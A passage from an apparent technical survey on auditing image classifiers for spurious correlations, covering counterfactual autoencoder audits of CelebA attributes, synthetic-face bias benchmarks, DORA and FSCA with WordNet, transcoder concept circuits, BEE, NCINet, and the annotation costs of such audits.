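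They highlight two pairs. "Male" and "big nose" are strongly correlated in both the labels and the predictions, but had a low relative change. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" are only weakly correlated, but had a high one. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a classifier need not share features between correlated attributes, and may share them between uncorrelated ones. Their results on a separate set of test images show that the direction matters:

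| Attribute removed | Attribute watched | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Big nose | Male | 0.00 |
| Male | Big nose | 0.24 |
| Pointy nose | Smiling | 0.29 |
| Smiling | Pointy nose | 0.02 |
| Wearing lipstick | Male | −0.41 |
| Male | Wearing lipstick | −0.39 |
| Wearing lipstick | Arched eyebrows | 0.41 |
| Arched eyebrows | Wearing lipstick | 0.00 |

The zero for "big nose" and "male" may partly reflect how confident the gender classifier is. Relative change uses probabilities, and a probability close to 0 or 1 barely moves when the underlying score changes a little. For nine of the 12 other attributes in these results, removing the attribute changed "male" by a relative amount of 0.01 or less. Comparing the raw scores instead would show whether the classifier ignores these features.

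The lipstick results support the earlier evidence that networks predict lipstick partly from gender. When the method removed the features behind "wearing lipstick", the probability of "male" rose by 0.41 for every 1.0 that the lipstick probability fell, and removing "male" raised the lipstick probability by nearly as much.

Cohen and colleagues judged for themselves which results were intuitive instead of collecting expected relations. They suspected a spurious correlation when they could think of no reason for a link, such as the one between "pointy nose" and "rosy cheeks".

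### Tests with planted and reduced correlations

To check that the measure responds to a known fault, Cohen and colleagues built a biased smile classifier by adding two existing ones together:

biased score = smiling + 0.3 × arched eyebrows

On one image, the relative change between "smiling" and "arched eyebrows" was 0.01 for the original smile classifier and 0.97 for the biased one. The eyebrows also visibly changed in the counterfactual image. An older method that alters pixels without an autoencoder covered the face in small swirls. This lowered the smile score but left the eyebrow score unchanged, so the method did not reveal the planted bias.

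The eyebrows account for 29% of the biased score's fall, not 97%, because the relative change of 0.97 must be multiplied by their weight of 0.3. The relative change measures how strongly another classifier responds, which can be much more than that classifier's share in the prediction. The test was also easy, because the planted cue was exactly the output of a classifier already in the audit.

Cohen and colleagues then measured networks trained with methods meant to reduce spurious correlations. GroupDRO uses group labels to minimise the error on the group where the network does worst. JTT trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the images the first got wrong. FLAC discourages features that encode a sensitive attribute, such as gender. The last column gives the area under the curve (AUC) on images that reverse the usual correlation, such as images of blond men. AUC is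 the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive image above a random negative one.

| Target and set-up | Training | Relative change | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird, watching "water" | Ordinary | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| | GroupDRO | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| | JTT | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Blond hair, watching "male" | Ordinary | −0.052 | 0.91 |
| | GroupDRO | 0.025 | 0.95 |
| Blond hair, watching "male" (FLAC set-up) | Ordinary | −0.081 | 0.77 |
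| | FLAC, weaker setting | −0.039 | 0.93 |
| | FLAC, stronger setting | −0.051 | 0.92 |

According to the abstract, all three methods reduced spurious correlations, but JTT increased the relative change. AUC also fell with JTT, so this result still supports the measure. Within each set-up, networks with a relative change closer to zero always had a higher AUC, which is encouraging but based on only eight networks.

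The size of the relative change is harder to interpret than the order. GroupDRO greatly improved the waterbird classifier but left a relative change of 0.25. Part of that change could come from the "water" classifier, which Cohen and colleagues trained on Waterbirds images. If waterbirds usually appeared over water in those images, the "water" classifier may also respond to birds.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this problem with a cow classifier and a chicken classifier that both lower their scores when they detect a beach. The two classifiers will appear related, even though the apparent relation has little to do with cows or chickens. The opposite error is also possible. A cow classifier that relies on beaches will seem unrelated to a beach classifier that relies on cows, because changing the beach does not change the cow. Cohen and colleagues suggest monitoring several classifiers for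 the same attribute, each trained on different data.

### What the autoencoder can draw

A counterfactual can only change features that the decoder can draw. In the X-ray study, Cohen and colleagues varied the size of z and judged the results by eye. With a large z, the method made spotty changes that did not clearly alter the disease. A smaller z let it change the size of the heart, but if z was too small, the decoder lost details such as the ribs. The audit would miss a classifier's reliance on any lost detail. For Waterbirds, the autoencoder was trained on a broad collection of photographs and had difficulty altering the relevant features.

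An autoencoder can also link attributes that the classifier does not. Suppose a decoder has mostly seen lipstick together with made-up eyes. A small move in z that removes the lipstick may also change the eyes and so lower the eyebrow score, even if the lipstick classifier never used the eyes. This could help explain why removing "wearing lipstick" lowered "arched eyebrows" by a relative amount of 0.41 while the reverse had no effect. Different gradient sizes could also produce that pattern.

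The results for noses are another reason for caution. "Big nose" and "pointy nose" behaved as opposites, since removing either one raised the other. Yet removing either one lowered "smiling", by relative amounts of 0.61 and 0.29 respectively. Perhaps the two nose classifiers use different parts of a smile, but changing a nose with the decoder may also tend to change the nearby cheeks and mouth.

The planted test provides a control, because the original smile classifier's counterfactual, made with the same autoencoder, left the eyebrows unchanged. The decoder could therefore change a smile without changing the eyebrows, at least on that picture. Comparing several classifiers through one autoencoder can separate some of the autoencoder's effects from those of the classifiers.

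### Faces that people have checked

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used human labels to separate the attributes of faces generated by StyleGAN2, which turns random numbers into a picture of a face. Crowd workers labelled 5,000 generated faces, and linear models fitted to these labels gave the direction in the generator's internal numbers that best tracked each attribute. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. Making each direction perpendicular to those of the other attributes largely removed this side effect.

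They generated 1,000 sets of eight faces that varied in skin tone, hair length and gender. Crowd workers labelled these 8,000 faces too, and they used the workers' labels in the analysis instead of the attributes the generator was supposed to produce. Each face had eight questions with five answers to each, which made 520,000 annotations over the two rounds. The annotations cost 1.2 cents each, or about $6,200 in total, and took about ten hours.

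The method changed the explanation for the errors of two gender classifiers. Both made the most errors on dark-skinned women in photographs of members of parliament. On the generated faces, skin tone had a negligible effect after controlling for the other attributes, but hair length, age, make-up and facial hair affected the error rate. Women with short hair, for example, were misclassified more often. Hair length and skin tone are correlated in the photographs, so an audit that ignored hair could mistake the effect of hair length for an effect of skin tone.

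Even these faces were not fully controlled. Lengthening a man's hair often added a beard, but the crowd workers had labelled facial hair, so the analysis could adjust for it. Changing a dark-skinned face from male to female tended to add earrings, which nobody had labelled. Earrings could have made dark-skinned women easier to classify, so the finding that skin tone had a negligible effect is less certain.

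Cohen and colleagues object that this approach takes manual effort and covers only attributes that people already have in mind. Their own method avoids both limits but omits the check, so if the decoder added a beard, the audit would count the beard as a feature the classifier used. Checking also remains laborious for other tasks. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023), which extended the use of synthetic faces to systems that judge whether two pictures show the same person, needed 555,000 annotations.

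### Where maps and counterfactuals disagree

Counterfactuals can distinguish features that share a location. Cohen and colleagues drew three kinds of heat map for "big nose" and "pointy nose", and all of them covered the nose in the same way. Relative change was −0.42 when the counterfactual method removed "big nose" and −0.86 when it removed "pointy nose", which showed that the two were opposites.

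Attention maps can show evidence even when no decoder can redraw it and nobody has trained a classifier for it. In the X-ray study, a radiologist who had viewed both heat maps and counterfactuals was sure that the classifier sometimes predicted a collapsed lung because the patient had a chest tube, which is used to treat the condition. Measuring that link with relative change would have required a separate classifier for chest tubes. A mask score would need only an outline of the tube, though a thin tube might not show up on a coarse grid.

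The two measures agree for lipstick and "male": the maps overlap by 0.94, and the relative change is about −0.4 in both directions. This agreement is better evidence than either number alone, because a coarse map and an entangled decoder would cause different errors.

The two measures disagree on blond hair and "male". The overlap was 0.72, but the relative change was only −0.05 to −0.08 in ordinarily trained networks. The studies used different networks, so this may not be a real conflict. Still, it suggests another explanation for why resampling left the overlap unchanged. If a network judges hair colour and gender from different features in the same part of the picture, as it seems to do with glasses and eyes, changing the label correlation would not necessarily move either map. The low accuracy on blond men would still be a fault, but the overlap would not measure it.

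## Relations among classes and internal concepts, checked against taxonomies and statistics

CelebA's 780 pairs of attributes are few enough to label by hand. ImageNet's 1,000 classes make 499,500 pairs, and a network's internal features, most of which have no names, make many more. Audits on this scale need a source of expected relations other than hand labels. Some researchers use an existing hierarchy of concepts. Others use how often concepts occur together, or compare a classifier's weights with the meanings of its class names.

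### Comparing classes by their top-scoring images

Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, measure how similarly a network treats two classes by using only the images that score highest for each. They first rescale every output to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over a set of images. They then split the images into n blocks and take from each block the image with the highest score for class i. Averaging the scores for classes i and j over these n images gives a pair of numbers, rᵢ. The top images for class j give a second pair, rⱼ, with the two classes in the same order. The Extreme-Activation distance depends on the angle between the two pairs:

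d = √[(1 − cos(rᵢ, rⱼ)) / 2]

Suppose the top images for "rocking chair" have average scores of 5 for "rocking chair" and 2 for "diaper", while the top images for "diaper" average 2 for "rocking chair" and 5 for "diaper". The cosine similarity between these two pairs of scores is 20/29, or 0.69, and the distance is 0.39. If each class's top images scored 0 for the other class, the distance would be 0.71. The distance exceeds 0.71 when the top images for one class lower the score for the other.

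This distance uses no gradients, so it is closer to an output correlation than to the learned relations of Zhang and colleagues. Two scores may rise together because the network uses the same feature for both classes, or because the images contain both objects.

Across eight ImageNet networks, the distance had an average correlation of 0.45 with four measures of how closely related the class names are. The ordinary correlation between outputs, calculated over all images, did almost as well (0.43). The main benefit of using so few images is that a person can look through them to see what two classes share, such as black and white stripes for "zebra" and "lionfish".

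### Adding a taxonomy

Members of the same group later combined this distance with a taxonomy in Function-Semantic Contrast Analysis (FSCA), which appeared in 2023. The taxonomy is WordNet, a database in which lexicographers arranged English concepts from general to specific. Each ImageNet class corresponds to a WordNet entry. FSCA uses the Wu–Palmer distance between two entries a and b:

d = 1 − 2 · depth(c) / [depth(a) + depth(b)]

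Here c is the most specific category that contains both, and depth is the number of steps from the top of the hierarchy. If two dog breeds are at depth 12 and share a parent at depth 11, their distance is 1 − 22/24, or 0.08. Two objects at depth 8 whose most specific shared category is at depth 2 have a distance of 1 − 4/16, or 0.75.

The two distances have different scales, so FSCA converts each to a percentile, which is the share of pairs with a smaller distance. The contrast score is

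contrast = percentile of WordNet distance − percentile of Extreme-Activation distance

A pair that is further apart in WordNet than 80% of pairs, but closer in the network than 99% of them, scores 0.80 − 0.01 = 0.79. High scores resemble the failure modes that Zhang and colleagues describe, since the network links classes that the standard keeps apart. Very low scores would resemble blind spots, but FSCA's developers focused on high scores.

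### How much the taxonomy adds

Some ImageNet photographs carry Chinese watermarks, and networks have learned to associate them with classes such as "carton" and "broom". FSCA's developers used this known fault as a test. In the networks GoogLeNet and DenseNet-161, they found 21 and 22 outputs, respectively, that reliably scored watermarked images above clean ones (AUC above 0.9). These outputs form 210 pairs in GoogLeNet and 231 in DenseNet-161. They kept the 2.5% of all pairs with the smallest Extreme-Activation distance and ranked them by contrast.

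The table shows how many known pairs appeared near the top of the ranking. The "even spread" columns show how many would appear there if the known pairs in the top 10,000 were spread evenly.

| Pairs inspected | GoogLeNet, found | GoogLeNet, even spread | DenseNet-161, found | DenseNet-161, even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Top 5,000 | 38 | 26 | 32 | 21 |
| Top 10,000 | 52 | 52 | 42 | 42 |

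The first filter left about 12,500 pairs, and the 10,000 inspected were four-fifths of those. A random four-fifths would have contained, on average, at least 42 known pairs for GoogLeNet and 34 for DenseNet-161. The inspected pairs contained 52 for GoogLeNet and 42 for DenseNet-161, so the taxonomy can account for only about 10 and 8 of them. The 10,000 were also 2% of all pairs before filtering, and a random 2% would contain only four or five known pairs in either network, so the ranking looks about ten times better than chance if the filter is ignored.

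After filtering, the percentile of the Extreme-Activation distance varies by at most 0.025, so WordNet determines nearly all of the order. In both networks, the top 5,000 contained about 1.5 times as many known pairs as an even spread would give. The ranking therefore helps somewhat, but the top 1,000 in DenseNet-161 contained no known pairs.

About three-quarters of the known pairs ranked below the top 10,000. One likely reason is that the distance used only ten images per class. If few of a class's top ten images have a watermark, the distance will hardly reflect the network's response to watermarks. The test also can't show how many of the other pairs are false alarms, because nobody knows which of them are spurious.

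### What the top-ranked pairs had in common

The developers then took the closest 1% of pairs from DenseNet-161 by Extreme-Activation distance, chose the 1,000 with the highest contrast, and inspected them by eye.

The developers attributed 32% of these relations to objects that often appear together, such as a plate and a Dungeness crab, which was cooked and served in the top images. Another 12.3% came from shared backgrounds, such as snow for "snowmobile" and "ski", and 2.6% came from artifacts such as watermarks. Roughly half the relations had an unintended cause, although the developers warn that a relation rarely has a single cause.

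Many of the other pairs looked alike. "Geyser", "volcano" and "steam locomotive" share clouds of smoke or steam, "waffle iron" and "manhole cover" share a grid, and "snow leopard" and "crossword puzzle" share a black-and-white pattern. These classes are far apart in WordNet, but people would not usually object to a network using smoke as evidence of a volcano.

A previously unreported relation linked "diaper" and "rocking chair". Many training images of rocking chairs show a seated child with no visible diaper, and ImageNet has no class for children. Pasting a child onto a picture of a rocking chair moved the prediction further towards "rocking chair". This test is better evidence than the ranking because it changes the suspected feature directly. The developers also found that "reel" was linked to two kinds of fish through the anglers in the pictures. The network confidently predicted a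 fish when shown an angler without one.

Diapers and rocking chairs had a contrast of 0.35. If they came from the filtered list, the percentile of their Extreme-Activation distance was at most 0.01, so their WordNet distance was at about the 35th percentile, smaller than for most pairs of classes. They could still rank highly because most pairs that the network treats as similar are even closer in WordNet.

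### Where WordNet is a poor standard

A taxonomy groups things by kind, but an auditor needs to know which things may serve as evidence for each other. A network that recognised zebras, impalas and gazelles by the savannah behind them would produce low contrast scores, because all three are hoofed mammals. FSCA did find a group of classes linked by savannah, but that group also included birds.

The taxonomy would suit face attributes even less well. Black hair and blond hair are both hair colours, so a taxonomy would place them close together, but Zhang and colleagues expected a strongly negative relation between them. WordNet also gives a distance for every pair, including doubtful ones that people labelling by hand can leave out.

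WordNet's links don't always match the relations that ordinary speakers think of. Cao, Teufel and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignment of Semantic Relation Knowledge between WordNet and Human Intuition*, asked 48 crowd workers to complete sentences such as "an orange is a kind of ...". More than 60% of the resulting word pairs had no direct link in WordNet. Some of these were linked through intermediate steps, but the number of steps correlated only weakly with how often people gave an answer (−0.09 for more general terms and −0.18 for more specific ones).

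This is only indirect evidence against FSCA. Cao and colleagues tested words with their own broader or narrower terms, while FSCA mostly compares classes in separate branches. They also measured path length instead of Wu–Palmer distance, and had only four people respond to each sentence. Still, both measures depend on how finely lexicographers divided each branch, which may not match people's judgments of how similar two things are.

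The FSCA paper compared 78 ImageNet networks with an ideal in which every pair of outputs is perpendicular, and found that more accurate networks came closer to it. But because this ideal doesn't use a taxonomy, it counts every relation between classes as a departure, even an expected one such as the similarity between two breeds of terrier.

### Searching for unusual neurons

WordNet cannot be applied directly to neurons inside a network because they have no class names. Bykov and colleagues instead looked for neurons that were unusually far from the others in Extreme-Activation distance. They reasoned that a watermark detector would stand out among neurons that respond to animals and furniture.

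DORA can work without photographs. For each neuron, it starts from random noise and adjusts the image until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. This helps when the training data are secret. For example, one neuron in CLIP seemed to respond to *Star Wars*, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most did not reveal this, because ImageNet has no *Star Wars* images.

In a ResNet-18, one of the outlying neurons distinguished images with Chinese watermarks from clean ones with an AUC of 0.94, and its nearest neighbours also responded to watermarks. In a DenseNet-121, a neuron detected Latin text with an AUC of 0.84. After the researchers retrained all the network's weights on chest X-rays, the neuron's AUC was still 0.81.

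The unusual neurons that DORA finds aren't necessarily faulty. Of 13 outliers in MobileNetV2, four showed patterns like Chinese characters. In CLIP, one of six outliers responded to white backgrounds, while the others seemed to detect rare but natural things. Like the method of Zhang and colleagues, DORA can also miss a widespread fault, because none of the affected neurons would be unusual.

### Concept circuits in vision transformers

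A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so its relation to another neuron can be hard to interpret. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* uses a cross-layer transcoder to break a vision transformer's activity into more specific features.

Each layer of a vision transformer has an attention step, which moves information between patches of the image, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each patch separately. Both add their results to a running total that later layers read. The transcoder is a second network that learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs. At layer l, its encoder turns the MLP's input xˡ into a long list of features zˡ, and its decoders combine the features from this layer and all earlier ones to estimate the MLP's output yˡ:

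zˡ = φ(Eˡxˡ)

yˡ ≈ Σₘ Dᵐˡzᵐ, for m from 1 to l

E and D are tables of learned weights, and φ sets low values to zero. A training penalty keeps most features at zero on any one input. The aim is for each active feature to stand for one recognisable concept, which people name by looking at the images that activate the feature most.

The weight between an earlier concept s and a later concept t measures how strongly the output of s drives t. Let d(s, l) be the list of numbers that s writes to layer l, and e(t) the list of encoder weights by which t reads its input. Then

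w(s → t) = [Σₗ d(s, l)] · e(t)

where the sum covers the layers between the two concepts. If s writes a total of (1, 2) and t reads with weights (0.5, 1), the weight is 2.5. Unlike the gradients that Zhang and colleagues used, these weights are the same for every image.

A large weight has no effect if the two concepts are never active together. The researchers therefore multiply each weight by the share of the data on which both concepts are active. If that share is 4%, a weight of 2.5 becomes 0.1.

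To check whether these adjusted weights matter, they randomly chose 50 ImageNet classes and replaced the ten most heavily weighted concepts for each class with their average activations. They compared the effect on accuracy with the effect of replacing concepts chosen in other ways.

| Network | Unchanged | Random concepts | Highest raw weight | Highest co-activation | Highest adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
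| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Vision transformer trained on labels | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Replacing the concepts with the highest adjusted weights did the most damage in all three networks. The result for CLIP is especially convincing because removing random concepts did no harm there. The adjusted weight seems to identify concepts that the networks depend on.

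### When a common shortcut counts as causal

The researchers then looked for spurious concepts automatically. For each class, they found the concept with the most influence on the class score and measured how often each earlier concept was active with it on images of that class. They drew these images from ImageNet and two other collections to reduce the bias of any one source.

| Weight to the class's main concept | Active together on images of the class | Verdict |
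|---|---|---|
| High | Rarely | Spurious |
| High | Often | Causal |
| Low | Often | Not useful for telling classes apart |

The rule flagged "graffiti" for "freight car" and "bird feeder" for "hummingbird". Earlier work had identified both as spurious features, so the examples are plausible. But two classes are too few to show how many shortcuts the rule finds or how often it wrongly flags a feature. People still have to interpret the concepts, although the researchers describe the discovery as automatic.

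The rule misclassifies many of the shortcuts that worry other researchers. On Waterbirds, for example, a network that relies on the water would give it a high weight, and the water and waterbird concepts would usually be active together, so the rule would classify the water as causal. The same would happen with eye make-up in a lipstick classifier.

Unlike Zhang and colleagues' method, which can flag a link however common it is in the data, the transcoder rule can only flag a link that is rare in its reference images. Using several image collections helps if one of them shows the class without the shortcut. But if photographers everywhere take most pictures of waterbirds near water, adding more photographs will not make the rule flag the link between waterbirds and water.

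The researchers warn that raw weights can be misleading when two concepts are seldom active together, which is also when the rule calls a concept spurious. They appear to use the adjusted weight, which should reduce this problem. Even so, a concept seldom active with the target generally needs a very large raw weight to rank highly.

In a separate experiment on Waterbirds, the researchers did improve the predictions of a linear classifier on top of CLIP by removing concepts that were important only on images with water or only on images with land. Accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds over land fell from 98% to 95%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active concepts cut accuracy on waterbirds over land to 22%. The experiment shows that the transcoder can isolate background features, but the images were already sorted by background, so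 it did not test whether the rule could detect the shortcut.

### Concepts close to a class's weights

BEE, formerly called WASP, starts with named concepts, whereas someone has to inspect the transcoder's features before they can be named. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) applies BEE to models such as CLIP, which represent pictures and phrases as lists of numbers, called embeddings, in the same space. A picture of a fire truck and the words "fire truck" should have similar embeddings.

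BEE adds one layer to CLIP, with a list of weights for each class. Each list starts as the embedding of the class name and changes during training on labelled images. Suppose the embedding of "fire truck" is (1, 0) and that of "firemen" is (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.6. If training changes the class weights to (0.8, 0.6), the dot product rises to 0.96. The weights are now closer to the embedding of "firemen", presumably because firemen often appear in the training images.

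To obtain candidate concepts, Păduraru and colleagues caption the training images automatically and extract key phrases. A language model and WordNet then remove phrases that name or closely relate to a class. The rest are ranked for class k by

score = wₖ · c − (lowest product of c with any class's weights)

where wₖ is the final list of weights for class k and c is the embedding of the phrase. BEE keeps the phrases above the point where the sorted scores level off.

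BEE treats as suspect any concept that lies close to a class's weights but isn't part of the class's meaning. Unlike FSCA, it can identify a shared feature that has no class of its own, such as a child. But because it filters out class names, it can't detect when one class serves as evidence for another.

The score also uses the final weights rather than their change during training, so in the example it would use 0.96 instead of the increase of 0.36. A phrase that CLIP already associated with the class name could therefore rank highly even if training had not moved the weights towards it.

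To test the suspect concepts on ImageNet, the researchers generated 1,000 images for each scenario and checked them by hand. They compared images of an animal alone with images of the same kind of animal with one of these concepts.

| Animal shown | Concept added | Correct, animal alone | Correct, concept added | Wrongly predicted as the suspected class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100% | 5.3% | 93.4% (fire truck) |
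| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | 36.6% (crossword) |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | 37.2% (American lobster) |

The last column is the most informative, because the classifier never predicted these classes for the animal alone. The loss of accuracy is harder to interpret, since any added object can draw attention from the animal. For the two dogs, more than half of the predictions went to classes that were neither the dog nor the suspected class. A comparison with unrelated objects would have helped separate this general distraction from the effect of a spurious correlation.

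The size of the effect also depends on the images. On 40 images from a different generator, half of which showed a firefighter, accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, and the classifier labeled every misclassified image "fire truck". Păduraru and colleagues report the same result for a small set of news photographs.

Networks trained on ImageNet without CLIP made similar mistakes. When firemen were in the picture, accuracy on peafowl fell from 100% to 30.1% for a ResNet-50 and to 55.9% for a large vision transformer. This suggests that much of the problem comes from ImageNet, not from CLIP's pretraining.

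BEE needs no images that contradict the shortcut, which is its main advantage over methods that look for patterns in errors. To test this, the researchers removed every such image from the training sets of Waterbirds and CelebA. They then penalised a classifier if its weights for one class were closer to a suspect concept than its weights for the other were. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 43.2% to 57.9%, compared with 46.6% when they used random concepts unrelated to the classes. On CelebA hair colour, it rose only from 9.6% to 10.4%, even though BEE had correctly linked "man" with hair that is not blond.

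The method can find only concepts that appear in the generated captions. It may also miss low-level cues, such as faint pixel patterns, that CLIP's embeddings do not preserve.

### Inferring which attribute influences which

None of these methods can show whether one attribute causes another. Wang and Boddeti (2022), in *Do learned representations respect causal relationships?*, try to infer this from learned features. They train a separate predictor for each of two attributes and take the features just before each predictor's final layer. Their method, NCINet, then uses these features to predict whether the first attribute influences the second, the second influences the first, or neither.

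An effect is often easier to predict from its cause than the cause is from the effect, which gives one clue to causal direction. Suppose x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and y = x². Knowing x gives y exactly. But if y is 1, x could be −1 or 1, and the best guess under squared error is 0. Averaged over all three values of x, the squared error is 2/3 when predicting x from y and zero when predicting y from x.

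NCINet combines this clue with a classifier trained on artificial data with known causes. The data use five kinds of function, some with a hidden factor that affects both variables. When Wang and Boddeti tested the method on a kind of function they had left out of training, it was right 75.17% of the time on average. The best existing method, which used only prediction errors, scored 71.43%, and guessing would score about 33%. NCINet did worst on linear functions (64.16%), where the prediction errors in the two directions tend to be similar.

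For real images, the measure was causal consistency, the share of image subsets in which the relation between the features matched the relation between the labels. Known relations were created by selecting images so that the labels followed a chosen pattern of cause and effect. On computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, consistency was between 0.79 and 0.99 for all six patterns.

The results were less even for faces, where the two attributes were whether the forehead was visible and whether the mouth was open. Consistency was 0.82 for a simple influence in one direction but 0.09 for the reverse. Selecting images cannot make an open mouth cause a visible forehead, so the "cause" in this test was only a statistical pattern in the labels.

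Weak relations are particularly hard to detect, and Wang and Boddeti acknowledge that they are difficult to distinguish from no relation. In an unaltered set of faces, a separate method suggested that smiling weakly affects how visible the eyes are. NCINet found the same relation in about 20% of subsets and no relation in the rest. For smiling and narrow eyes in CelebA, NCINet's consistency was 0.82, compared with 0.00 and 0.01 for two other methods. When the researchers removed "no relation" as a possible output for one of those methods, its results mostly matched NCINet's.

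Causal consistency is also a problematic standard for an audit because it compares the features with the dataset's labels, so a network that faithfully learned a skewed dataset could score highly. In addition, the correct answer for NCINet is "no causal relation" both when two attributes are independent and when a hidden factor causes both but neither influences the other. Lipstick and eye make-up are probably an example of the second case, because both depend on a person's decision to wear make-up. NCINet could therefore give the correct answer for the pair even if the lipstick classifier relied on the eyes.

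## What the annotation costs

Most of these audits need people to judge image attributes, relations between two attributes, image regions or features inside the network. The number of judgements grows at a different rate for each type.

| What a person judges | How the number grows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an image has an attribute | Images × attributes | 8.1 million for CelebA |
| How two attributes should be related | n(n − 1)/2 for n attributes | 780 for CelebA, 499,500 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes |
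| Where a part of the face or object is | Images × parts | Up to 570,000 for the 19 face parts in CelebAMask-HQ |
| Whether a feature in the network belongs to the class | Classes × features inspected | 5,000 for ImageNet, at five per class |

### Are relation labels cheap?

Zhang and colleagues argue that their audit needs little annotation because it takes on the order of n² labels for n attributes, while training a new network can take thousands or millions of labelled images. By label count, they are right about CelebA, which has about 10,000 image labels for every pair of attributes. With the same number of images, a dataset would need more than 405,000 attributes before pairs outnumbered image labels.

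The advantage is much smaller when each image has a single class label. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, while its training set has about 1,300 images per class, or 1.3 million labels. With that many images per class, pairs outnumber image labels once there are more than 2,601 classes.

The comparison also leaves out the image labels used to train the audited network. The network can reveal a relation between two attributes only if it has an output for each, and it learned those outputs from image labels. CelebA already has these labels, so Zhang and colleagues could leave them out of the annotation count. But suppose a developer suspects that a lipstick classifier relies on eye make-up, which is not among CelebA's 40 attributes. Adding it would take only 40 new relation labels but 202,599 new image labels.

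Leaving out doubtful pairs saves less work than it seems to, because someone has to consider a pair before deciding that it is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues left out about a quarter of the CelebA pairs and nearly half of the SUN pairs. Using fewer attributes saves more work. All 102 SUN attributes would make 5,151 pairs, almost 19 times as many as the 24 that Zhang and colleagues used. Wu and colleagues found 12 CelebA attributes that people can label with at least 95% consistency, and those make only 66 pairs.

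A developer who cares about a single target needs to label even fewer pairs. Lipstick, for example, forms 39 pairs with the other CelebA attributes. However, the method sets its standard for each label using all the pairs with that label, and only nine CelebA pairs were "definitely negative". A set of 39 pairs might contain none, in which case the developer would have to label other pairs to set that standard.

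### What published datasets paid

Zhang and colleagues give no price or working time for their relation labels, but such figures are available for several other image datasets. For the SUN Attribute database, Patterson and colleagues showed crowd workers 48 pictures at a time and asked them to click on those with a given attribute. Each task paid 3 cents at first, and 5 cents plus a 10% bonus once a worker had proved accurate. About 800 people took part. The general crowd labeled the whole database once, and 38 trusted workers labeled it twice more.

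If the general crowd earned the lower rate and the trusted workers the higher one, the three rounds cost about $4,300 in pay. The researchers also discarded more than a million early labels, which would add at least $600. They checked about 1,200 of the labels themselves and judged roughly 93% of them reasonable.

For *COCO Attributes*, Patterson and Hays (2016) had three workers judge each of 20,112 objects for 196 attributes, at a total cost of about $7,240 including Amazon's fee. Doing the same for the remaining 285,000 objects would have cost $102,600.

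To reduce this cost, they relied on the average object having only about nine of the 196 attributes. For each object, their algorithm estimates which attribute is most likely for that kind of object, workers say whether the object has it, and the algorithm uses their answer to choose the next question. Asking about only 20 attributes per object would cost $26,712 for 265,000 objects. This cuts the number of questions by 90% but the cost per object by only about 72%, because each new task costs 70% as much as an old one but contains only about a quarter as many judgements.

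Classifiers trained on these cheaper labels performed about as well as those trained on complete ones. But the shortcut is risky for an audit. Annotators first check for attributes that usually occur together, so the labels they skip are more likely to be the unusual combinations, such as a man wearing lipstick, that would expose a spurious correlation.

Prices per judgement vary enormously:

| Source | Judgement | Cost per judgement |
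|---|---|---|
| Patterson and colleagues | Click on scenes with one attribute | 0.06–0.11 cents |
| Patterson and Hays | Tick all attributes that apply | 0.06 cents |
| Patterson and Hays, cheaper method | Check one likely attribute | 0.17 cents |
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | Rate one property of a generated face | 1.2 cents |
| Commercial quotes for CelebA-style labels | Answer yes or no for one attribute | 1.3–6.1 cents |
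| Extension of Salient ImageNet | Judge one feature of a network and give reasons | 10 cents |

The commercial quotes come from *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (Lu and Zhong, 2024). At those prices, labelling all of CelebA once would cost between $107,000 and $490,000. The lowest crowd prices depend on showing workers dozens of pictures or attributes at once, and they exclude the researchers' own time. Patterson and Hays, for example, wrote an entrance quiz, reviewed workers who disagreed too often, and made more than 4,000 annotations themselves.

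### A budget for one audit

To make a rough budget from these figures, suppose a developer has an unlabeled face dataset the size of CelebA. Three workers label each image at the COCO Attributes rate, and five workers judge each relation at 12 cents, which is the Salient ImageNet rate plus a 20% fee. That rate is probably too high for relations, since workers can judge them without looking at pictures.

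| Work | Judgements | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Label 202,599 images for 40 attributes | 24.3 million | $14,900 |
| Label the 780 relations | 3,900 | $468 |
| Add one attribute: image labels | 608,000 | $372 |
| Add one attribute: relation labels | 200 | $24 |
| For comparison, label 499,500 relations between ImageNet classes | 2.5 million | $299,700 |

For faces, the relation labels make up about 3% of the total annotation, so Zhang and colleagues are right that they add little work if the image labels already exist or the developer needed them anyway. The claim fails for ImageNet, where labelling every pair of classes would take about 31,000 hours at 45 seconds per judgement. WordNet can supply distances for all these pairs without human labelling, but the distances often differ from the relations people have in mind.

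The developer could instead spend the $468 on labels for a test set, paying three workers to label about 6,400 new photographs for all 40 attributes. A combination that appears in 1% of them would have around 64 images, enough to notice a drop of 34 points, the average for Zhang and colleagues' top five failure modes. This test needs no access to the network's internals, but someone has to find the photographs, and a combination much rarer than 1% would hardly appear.

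### Judging features instead of pairs

When there are many classes, asking what the network uses for each class takes less annotation than asking about every pair. Singla and Feizi (2021) took the per-class approach in *Salient ImageNet*, using a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, misleading changes to its images. The neurons of such networks tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise.

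The network has 2,048 neurons just before its output, too many to inspect for every class. Singla and Feizi therefore ranked them by how much each adds to a class's score:

importance = average activation on images predicted as the class × weight from the neuron to the class

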